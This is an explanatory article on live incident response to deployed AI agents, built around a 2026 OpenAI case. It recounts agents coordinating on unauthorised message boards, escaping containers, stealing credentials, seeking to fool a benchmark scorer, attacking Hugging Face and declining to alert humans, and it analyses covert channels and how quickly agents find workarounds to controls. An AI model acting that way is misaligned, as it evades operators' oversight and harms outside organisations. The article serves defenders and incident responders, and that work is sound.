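# Live incident response when deployed AI agents misbehave

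## What counts as an agent incident and what a response consists of

Incident response is the work of limiting the damage, removing the cause and restoring normal operation after an organisation discovers a problem in its computer systems. Security teams developed it mainly for break-ins by outsiders, but in 2026 several AI companies needed it for problems that began with their own software. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that said that summer their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

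An agent is a language model running in software that lets it take actions with tools, over many steps, towards a goal. The operator is the organisation or team that runs the agents and can change or stop them. Live incident response is what the operator does in the minutes, hours and days after finding agents acting outside their instructions. This is hard because the agents may work around whatever the operator changes. The best-documented case is the OpenAI incident of May to July 2026, in which agents in training and testing exchanged notes on an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

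### The parts of an agent deployment

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, but it cannot act on a computer by itself. Surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, reads the model's output, carries out any action the output specifies, and feeds the result back to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

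The actions available to the agent are its tools. In the research environment that OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes, these tools included a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. The agent's commands ran in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that restricts what code can run and what it can affect.

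An agent usually needs a credential to use a service outside the sandbox. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to the service who is asking and what they may do. OpenAI gave a large number of its research agents the same credential for the internal server that supplied software packages. That server also stored files that other agents could read, and shared storage like this can become a channel. A channel is any route by which agents pass information to one another or to the outside, whether or not anyone intended it.

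The last part is the program that launches agents and assigns them work. It is easy to forget because it does nothing suspicious itself, but it can start a great many agents at once. Experiments that OpenAI began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In some deployments, agents can also start other agents and delegate work to them.

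An operator can intervene at any of these parts. Partial measures, such as removing a tool, closing a channel or withdrawing a credential, take away some of the agents' abilities but leave them running. A full halt ends all running work of the affected agents and blocks new work from starting. The block has to cover the launching program, because if that program keeps assigning tasks, new agents will replace the ones the operator has just ended.

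### Control incidents and near-misses

Agents make mistakes all the time, and most of these mistakes need only a correction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines the events that call for a response. This voluntary guidance, published in October, was written by a centre for AI standards (CAISSI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

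The "super intelligence" in the guidance's title refers to AI systems that already exist. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, and the guidance follows it. Its "SI agents" are advanced AI agents, meaning systems with at least one generative model, plus software and tools, that carry out actions on their own to pursue a goal. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test such agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added that the practices may also suit those who deploy them.

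NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that define the task or keep it under human oversight, whether explicit or implicit. An agent can therefore cause a control incident by breaking an unwritten rule, provided the rule was clear from the set-up. The incident need not harm an outside party or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the misuse of physical machinery.

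A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An agent's failed attempt to escape its sandbox would normally qualify. The category exists because such an attempt may expose a weak control before an agent gets past it.

NSA (2026), in the press release for the guidance, describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent has defeated an internal restriction but not yet touched anything beyond it, that is a control incident under the full definition but arguably not under the press release. The full definition is more useful to a responder because the best time to act is before any outside impact. It still leaves the meaning of "significant" to judgement, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

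An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. This definition excludes hijacked agents, such as one that obeys a command an attacker has hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. The agencies also exclude models with deliberately planted backdoors. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, had drawn a similar distinction at a NIST workshop in May, between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject, where harm arises from misuse or malfunction. When an agent has been hijacked, responders can look for the attacker's instructions and cut them off. If the action was uninstructed, the cause lies in the model, the task or the environment. An operator may not know in the first minutes which kind of incident it faces.

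The definition is less clear about instructions that come from another agent. OpenAI reported that during its incident, one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It is debatable whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". Since no person had directed either agent to attack Hugging Face, it seems most natural to call the whole chain of actions uninstructed.

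A control incident can overlap with a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines by its effect on information and information systems. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which start from the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which happen to a system or the information it holds. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both.

The guidance arranges its ten practices in five stages:

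| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
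| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

### The response cycle

These stages build on NIST Special Publication 800-61, which security teams have long used as a reference. Its second revision, published in 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons informed the next round of preparation.

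An ordinary break-in illustrates the central terms of incident response. An intruder uses a stolen password to plant a malicious program on a company's server. In detection, an analyst notices the odd login and confirms that it is hostile. In containment, the team disconnects the server and disables the account, so the program is still on the disk but can no longer spread or do more harm. In eradication, the team deletes the program, replaces the password and closes the weakness that let the intruder in. In recovery, the team restores the server from a clean copy, reconnects it and watches it for a while.

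Eradication requires more knowledge than containment. A team can disconnect a server without understanding the attack, but it must find the cause to remove it. A contained system may also appear normal, and a team that assumes the problem is fixed will reconnect the system with the cause still in place.

The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the circle with the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect are the standing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Lessons from all six feed back continuously. The model changed because incidents, which in 2012 were fairly rare, narrow and usually dealt with in a day or two, are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from. The revision therefore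 advises teams to share many lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to end. It also no longer gives detailed technical instructions, which change too fast for a single fixed document, and it leaves organisations free to keep whichever model of the cycle suits them.

The continuous loop suits agents better than the old circle did. If the agents' behaviour shifts after each intervention, the team has to use what it learns from a failed block in its next move, possibly within the hour. In other respects the loop suits agents poorly. Every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks of this type do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. It warns that an operator who cannot tell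 how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the work still to do.

### What it means for agents to adapt

Agents adapt to an intervention when the operator removes one method they were using to breach a limit and they keep breaching it with another. This can happen in three ways, which look alike from outside but need different remedies.

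The simplest case is re-routing by a single agent. A block reaches the model as text, often an error message, and the model's next output may be a different attempt at the same thing. In July 2026, for example, one OpenAI agent was blocked by the outbound network controls and then reached the internet through an internal service, according to OpenAI's technical report. The same persistence makes agents useful when a legitimate approach fails. Ending the agent's run stops the re-routing, because the model itself hasn't changed and what the agent has learned about the obstacle exists only in its own working text. A new agent on the same task would have to find the workaround again.

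Once agents share a workaround, ending the run of the agent that found it is not enough, because the others can still read about it. Agents in the OpenAI incident posted their methods of reaching the internet on the message board, and other agents picked them up. The response also has to address the shared note, the channel that carries it, and the weakness it describes.

An operator can wipe every note and close every known channel without removing a tendency the model learned in training. Fresh copies of the model start with it, even if the shared storage is empty and no other agent is running. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any unauthorised shortcut that led to a high score. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed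 to the model behind most of the incident and found that the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply during training, while the overall rate stayed roughly flat. The remedy is to withdraw or retrain the affected version of the model and, until then, to rely on limits that work regardless of the model's tendencies.

It can be hard to tell whether agents are repeating a habit learned in training or arriving at the same idea again. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the package server, which also cleared the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board in a different form. OpenAI had trained their model while the first board existed, which is consistent with habit. But the agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to copy, so the later agents could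 have come up with the idea independently too. Running the same tasks in a clean environment on a version of the model from before that training would help separate the two explanations.

### How agents differ from an ordinary intruder

A misbehaving agent already has access that the operator gave it, so it need not leave the traces of a break-in that defenders know how to look for. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with the shared credential the company had issued, without exploiting a vulnerability. An alarm for stolen passwords or unfamiliar programs would not detect this. The closest parallel in conventional security is an employee who misuses a valid account. Operators do, however, have a large advantage over the victims of a break-in, because they own the model, the program that launches the agents and the machines, and can often read the agents' written reasoning.

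The number and speed of agents make it harder for human responders to keep up. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If most of that traffic fell in the week METR chiefly studied, the agents exchanged about seven items a minute around the clock, more than any human responder could read as they arrived. With so many agents making attempts in parallel, one is also likely to find any gap in the defences. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise operators to design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

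None of this is wholly new. Computer worms also copy themselves, human intruders leave back doors, and OpenAI itself wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But agents leave behind material that can be used to regain access, even when nobody planned a return. Ending an agent's process (the running program) does not remove the files it wrote, the accounts it created or any keys it copied elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

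## The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026, intervention by intervention

OpenAI's staff intervened twice. On 5 and 6 July 2026 they rebuilt a server that agents had taken over, then let the agents' evaluation resume. Starting on 19 July, they stopped the evaluation and, over the next ten days, withdrew the model behind most of the activity. Between the two interventions, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose security team shut them out without knowing whose they were.

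### An evaluation with reduced safeguards

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each task gives the agent a target program and one specified flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it broke in. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

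OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without several safeguards that it uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with its products' instructions and surrounding software, and preliminary results showed that these could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would behave like this, and is more useful as a record of what happened after each intervention.

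Two models took part in the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

### From the first notes to the outage

The message board began in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It attacked the package server to try to get online and failed, but left a file on the server in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file for its task wrote a note to the server asking whether any other agent had it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the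 board.

Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents were going online without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response to this, and has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), whose timeline comes from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the board was still there on 11 June, when OpenAI began training the persistent research model. During its training, the new model could use the package server and read what earlier models had left there.

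On 26 June, ExploitGym agents used another flaw in the package server to make themselves administrators, and created two accounts there. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic probe of a network for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the internal network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

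OpenAI's technical report gives no reasons for this advice. An evaluation that instructs agents to hack will set off security alarms, so the responders may have taken the sweep for a side effect of normal work. The agents continued, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on the package server, which gave them lasting control of it. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the server and it stopped working. This outage, a week after the alert, led to the first intervention.

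### The clean-up of 5 and 6 July

Responders who investigated the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas on the server) and add-on programs that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. Later that day they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

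By 01:16 UTC on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running without the old messages. Over the two days they also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that develops the server software.

The repairs worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. But the responders had diagnosed a compromised server and dealt only with that. They did not change the model or the impossible tasks, and agents still shared a server where they could leave traces for one another. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point or see how significant the communication between agents was. The responders of 27 June had seen the board, but this knowledge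 had not reached the leaders a week later.

OpenAI allowed the evaluations to restart on 7 July. The earliest run that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public website. The new defences had been in place for almost two days by then, but they may have been exposed to the evaluation's agents for only about three hours.

By 17:00 that day, agents were exchanging notes on the new server by a different method. Around 23:00 another agent, unaware of those notes, started the board that became the main one. Posting there required only the minimal permissions agents needed to install packages, so removing the shared credential had not prevented it. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages.

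The board also let an agent's work continue without it. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that founded it was running low on budget (the amount of computation OpenAI had allotted to its run). The founder passed its notes to a newly started agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Ending only the founder's run after that point would have achieved little.

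OpenAI reports no alert about any of this until 19 July. The agents did not raise one either. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone.

### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

The agents on the board were mainly trying to cheat. Those with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the program that scored ExploitGym, and within hours they had worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into the target. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR concluded that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

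The agents searched Hugging Face for anything that might help. Accounts differ on what they mainly wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions, according to its technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes. OpenAI describes the motive in much the same way. METR, which had the agents' written reasoning, concluded that information about the scorer mattered more to them. It had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most were looking for both.

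On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of several Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software to obtain credentials for its production systems. They ran their first command on those systems at 16:07 UTC. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single worker process to having administrator access on several clusters of servers.

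METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another identified the activity as malicious and stayed out.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them, because it had not seen the agents discuss many of them running out of budget at the same time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to stop the attack, which the company had not yet noticed.

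This was in effect an accidental partial halt, and the attack slowed but continued. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the Hugging Face timeline by the IT company noze, lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR thinks the lack of useful finds also contributed to the decline. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's private network late on 12 July and copied source code from it about two hours later.

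Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion sooner. According to noze, several of its security systems had produced warnings, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. The company eventually detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. On 13 July its security team cut the agents' network access. The last action the company recorded came at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the agents had first extracted production credentials. Hugging Face also contacted the cloud company Modal to have the agents shut out of a Modal customer's application, which they had been using as an outside base.

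Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then closed the entry paths, removed the attacker's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also revoked and rotated the affected credentials and began to rotate others as a precaution.

The team reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs it had retrieved from the outside base during its response. The commercial AI models it first tried for the analysis refused to process the attack code, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. The team found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

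METR quotes three agents that were running when they lost access. One noted that its credential had become invalid and told the board that this line of work was dead. Another received error messages, attributed them to an overloaded service and decided to wait. The third considered obtaining a new token, then also decided to wait. None of them immediately tried to get around the lockout, but three cases are too few to show how agents generally react to one.

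Hugging Face's measures held, while OpenAI's had failed within days. One likely reason is that Hugging Face dealt with the entry paths, the stolen credentials, the network access and the outside base in a single response, so an agent that lost one of them could not fall back on another. The company was also lucky, because most of the attacking agents had stopped a day and a half earlier for unrelated reasons. It could protect only its own systems. That same morning, without anyone at OpenAI knowing, agents had used another flaw in OpenAI's package server to steal the key that signs its administrator credentials.

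### The second response, 19 to 29 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing which model had been behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It discovered its own part in the matter only after an alert on 19 July, which at first seemed unconnected. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes after that alert. OpenAI's chronology lists what happened in between:

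| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by identities linked to the package server. |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, among them credentials for the monitoring tool itself. |
| 15:59 | Agents break out of their container (an isolated environment for running software) and take full control of the machine underneath. |
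| 16:35 | Agents start a workload with high privileges. A second one soon gains access to a copy of a machine's disk. |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server. |
| 17:00 | An agent takes over connection points in the evaluation that other agents are using. |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned ExploitGym task. |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active runs and disabling ExploitGym. |

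OpenAI does not explain how the responders spent the afternoon. They must have spent part of it finding the source, because they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. If they had stopped the right runs within the first two hours, the agents would not have reached the stored secrets or the underlying machine. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

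The danger continued after the runs stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account from 16:48 remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders had begun stopping runs. Anyone who had its password could have used it until then.

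OpenAI went much further this time than it had on 6 July. It blocked ExploitGym from launching and initially denied every workload in the research environment access to outside networks. OpenAI had repaired the package server after the first compromise, but now it cut off the agents' access to the server and later removed the server from the environment. It also reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster.

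The link to Hugging Face emerged during this work, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted the company so that it could replace the credentials, two of which it had already rotated in its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

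Withdrawing the model took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the persistent model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it identified and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the same family, which handled little traffic. The 23 July report had been wrong for six days, even though OpenAI had built the models and owned the machines they ran on.

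OpenAI's chronology contains no further unauthorised action by agents after 17:37 on 19 July. Stopping the runs and blocking new ones seems to have worked, but responders took so many other steps over the following days that it is hard to separate their effects. Withdrawing the persistent model alone would not have been enough, because the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July with a leftover key ran on a different model.

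### What the outside investigators could check

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from one investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. From these they counted about 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack.

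The count of participants on the board is fairly reliable. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered around 30% of the relevant activity. After they noted this in their draft, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To test the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more.

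The figure of 700 attackers is less certain, because it depends on a judgement about what each agent was doing. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. That model had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of it lying in the analysis, but could not rule this out, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR also found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

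OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

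For incident response, the narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the redactions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the events of 19 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Hugging Face's findings support parts of that report, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. But no independent investigator has published an examination of why the staff let the run continue on 27 June, or of what happened between the alert and the first stop on 19 July.

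### Did the agents adapt to the clean-up?

Most of the agents in July were not opening new routes in response to OpenAI closing old ones, because they had not been running during the clean-up and had not encountered it. The agents that built the new boards on 8 July were new runs, which started after the clean-up with no messages from the old board to read.

Judging by its transcript, the agent that founded the main board does not seem to have been responding to a block either. It discovered that it could create entries on the server while it was looking for code and other information. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents might read these entries and used one to ask for help. In its reasoning, it treated this as a new idea.

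The founder had, however, been trained while the first board was still in use. OpenAI's later review found that agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. The company thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. The two separate starts on 8 July fit this explanation, since copies of a model with the same learned tendency could be expected to act on it independently.

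Learned habit probably doesn't fully explain the message boards, since the May agents had no board to copy. The July agents faced the same conditions, and only one of the tens of thousands had to think of leaving a note. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which had presumably never seen OpenAI's server. If this were a fixed habit, the founder should not have taken seven hours to start the board. Most likely, training made the agents more likely to think of the idea, and the circumstances then prompted it.

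Nobody outside OpenAI can easily determine how much each contributed. METR could not run the persistent model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, which was a sensible precaution but makes a controlled comparison harder.

Individual agents did adapt to obstacles during their own runs, as one did when it got past the outbound network controls on 9 July. But this adaptation contributed less to the failure of the clean-up than the contest reading suggests. Even agents that never noticed a block could have rebuilt the board, because the restart brought back a model with the same tendencies, the same impossible tasks and a shared server.

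A more thorough repair of the server might have delayed the July agents, but it probably would not have stopped them, because METR found that they had several other ways to communicate, some of them outside the package server. In the September update of *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but has since concluded that models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) on hard tasks drove the intrusion. If that is right, the most consequential decision of early July was to restart the evaluation before anyone had explained why the agents were talking to each other.

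## Removing a channel, a tool or a permission while the agents keep running

Most of OpenAI's changes on 5 and 6 July limited what agents could do on the package server, and the evaluation then resumed. Partial measures like these let useful work continue, but the agents keep their goal and all their other abilities, so they may find another way to do what the operator wanted to prevent.

### A scale of partial measures

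The table lists seven measures, roughly in order of how much they take away. Withdrawing a credential is also a partial measure, but it has its own difficulties.

| Measure | What the operator does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agents to stop | Adds an instruction to their input | Every ability |
| Blocking one action | Rejects a particular command or request | Other ways to the same result |
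| Making storage read-only | Prevents agents from adding or changing files | Everything already stored there |
| Removing a tool | Takes away the browser, for example | Tools that overlap with it, such as a command line that can also fetch web pages |
| Closing a channel | Shuts one route by which agents exchange information | Any other resource they share |
| Cutting outbound network access | Blocks connections to the outside | Internal services, some with outside connections of their own |
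| Isolating one agent | Cuts it off from other agents and the outside | The other agents, and any notes it left them |

Telling agents to stop leaves their channels, tools and permissions in place, so it works only if they comply. OpenAI reports that agents on its message board sometimes complied with each other's requests. They waited when one agent asked them to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, but another agent complained that a peer ignored its requests to pause. This is weak evidence about how they would treat an order from the operator. OpenAI also found that its products' instructions and software sharply reduce such attacks, but those agents had the instructions from the start, so the finding doesn't show whether agents would obey an order given during an incident. An order to stop takes almost no effort and can accompany a technical measure, but it can't replace one.

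To block individual actions, an operator needs something that judges each action before it runs. OpenAI's coding product Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews commands that require elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That is a good result for a single agent that makes a mistake, but it is less reassuring when hundreds of agents try variations on the same action, because one missed variation may be enough to cause harm.

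Cutting outbound access leaves a similar gap if an internal service can still reach the internet, as OpenAI's package server could. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access. It also isolates them from the network at two separate layers, so that a flaw in one should not give them access.

### Why closing a channel is hard

This difficulty predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data to the program's owner. Even without access to other people's files, the program can leak data through anything that it can affect and its owner can observe.

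Lampson sorted these routes into three categories. Storage channels are files and other places where one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, exist to carry other information, but the amount billed could encode private data. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, a program might alternate between heavy and light use of a computer while another program measures how fast its own work runs. Other activity on the computer makes this signal noisy, but suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the first program has some effect on the second program's speed.

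Even read-only access can be a channel, as one of Lampson's examples shows. Some systems block one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program that can only read the file can therefore signal to a second program by opening and closing it, which makes the second program's attempts to write fail or succeed. Each attempt conveys one bit, and two more files can serve as clocks to keep the programs synchronized.

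OpenAI's package server offered agents several storage channels. In May they wrote messages in files, and after the July clean-up they used folder names instead. METR found that agents could notice one another even before anyone left a message, because the server's cache (its store of earlier downloads) showed what others had fetched. A channel can also lie outside the operator's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used a German wiki to coordinate. An operator can block its agents from such a site, but needs the site's owner to remove the agents' notes.

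Lampson considered several remedies. Total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program, would work but is impractical because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system. A looser rule lets a confined program call an untrusted one if that program is confined too. OpenAI's set-up did not meet this condition because it confined the agents but not the package server they relied on.

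The operator can also control what a program puts into a channel, for instance by slowing it down so that its speed reveals nothing. Because this can take a lot of resources, Lampson offers a less demanding alternative, which is to tolerate the channel but limit how much it can carry. For agents, the operator might cap requests per hour or require names to come from a fixed list. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters contains 240 bits, so a channel limited to 10 bits an hour would need a day to carry it. But an agent could still use that channel to signal its presence to another agent in six minutes, since that takes only one bit.

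To block every channel, an operator must first list them all. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

Deleting a message board removes one place for agents to leave notes, but they can still communicate if they share another resource and have a reason to look for each other. To prevent communication, the operator has to stop them from sharing resources, for example by giving each agent its own copy of the package server. Silence on the old channel doesn't show that this has worked, because the agents may have moved to another. A better test is to put a unique, harmless string in one agent's files and search for it in the other agents' transcripts. If it appears there, a channel is still open, even if the operator doesn't know which one.

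### How quickly agents find a substitute

The more agents there are, the sooner one of them is likely to find a substitute for the lost ability. In a simple model, each of *n* agents searches independently and finds a substitute at a rate of *r* per hour. The probability that a given agent has found nothing after *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). The probability that all *n* have found nothing is e^(−*nrt*), so the average wait until the first discovery is 1/(*nr*) hours.

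At *r* = 0.001, one agent takes 1,000 hours on average to succeed, or about six weeks, but with a thousand agents the first success takes only one hour on average. The operator may have much less time than that, because there is a 10% chance that one of the thousand agents succeeds within the first six and a half minutes.

Only the product of *n* and *r* matters, so shutting down 90% of the agents gives the operator as much time as making the substitute ten times harder to find. The operator can usually be more certain of having achieved the first, because it can count its agents but cannot observe *r* directly.

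Even a tiny discovery rate per agent can be too high. METR's figure of tens of thousands of agents is the total launched in the July experiments, not the number running at any one time. But suppose 10,000 had been running for 20 hours before one of them started the first new board on 8 July. That would be one discovery per 200,000 agent-hours, which is almost 23 years of running time for a single agent.

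For agents to communicate through a channel, one agent has to discover it and another has to find the message left there. OpenAI found cases in training where agents wrote notes to shared systems as a memory aid, or just to test the system. Other agents later found the notes and inferred that they were not the only agents there.

The main objection to this calculation is that copies of one model are not independent. They share weights and often tools and instructions, so they tend to try the same things. If a thousand agents made identical attempts in the same order, they would search no faster than one, and the average wait would go back to 1,000 hours. Real copies fall somewhere between identical and independent, because a model's output is somewhat random and the agents often have different tasks.

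Because the copies share weights, the operator's uncertainty about *r* also applies to all of them at once. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.0019, if the model is good at finding the substitute, or 0.0001, if it is bad at it. The average rate is still 0.001, but a thousand copies would take about half an hour at the higher rate and ten hours at the lower one. The average time is therefore 5.3 hours, compared with one hour if *r* were exactly 0.001.

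This kind of correlation lengthens the average wait and makes it more likely that the measure either fails quickly, probably for many agents at about the same time, or holds against all of them for much longer. Early silence is therefore evidence of the slower case. In the example, three quiet hours would make the slow case about 220 times as likely as the fast one, but the expected wait from that point would still be only ten more hours. The operator should count only the hours in which agents were running and had a reason to look for a substitute.

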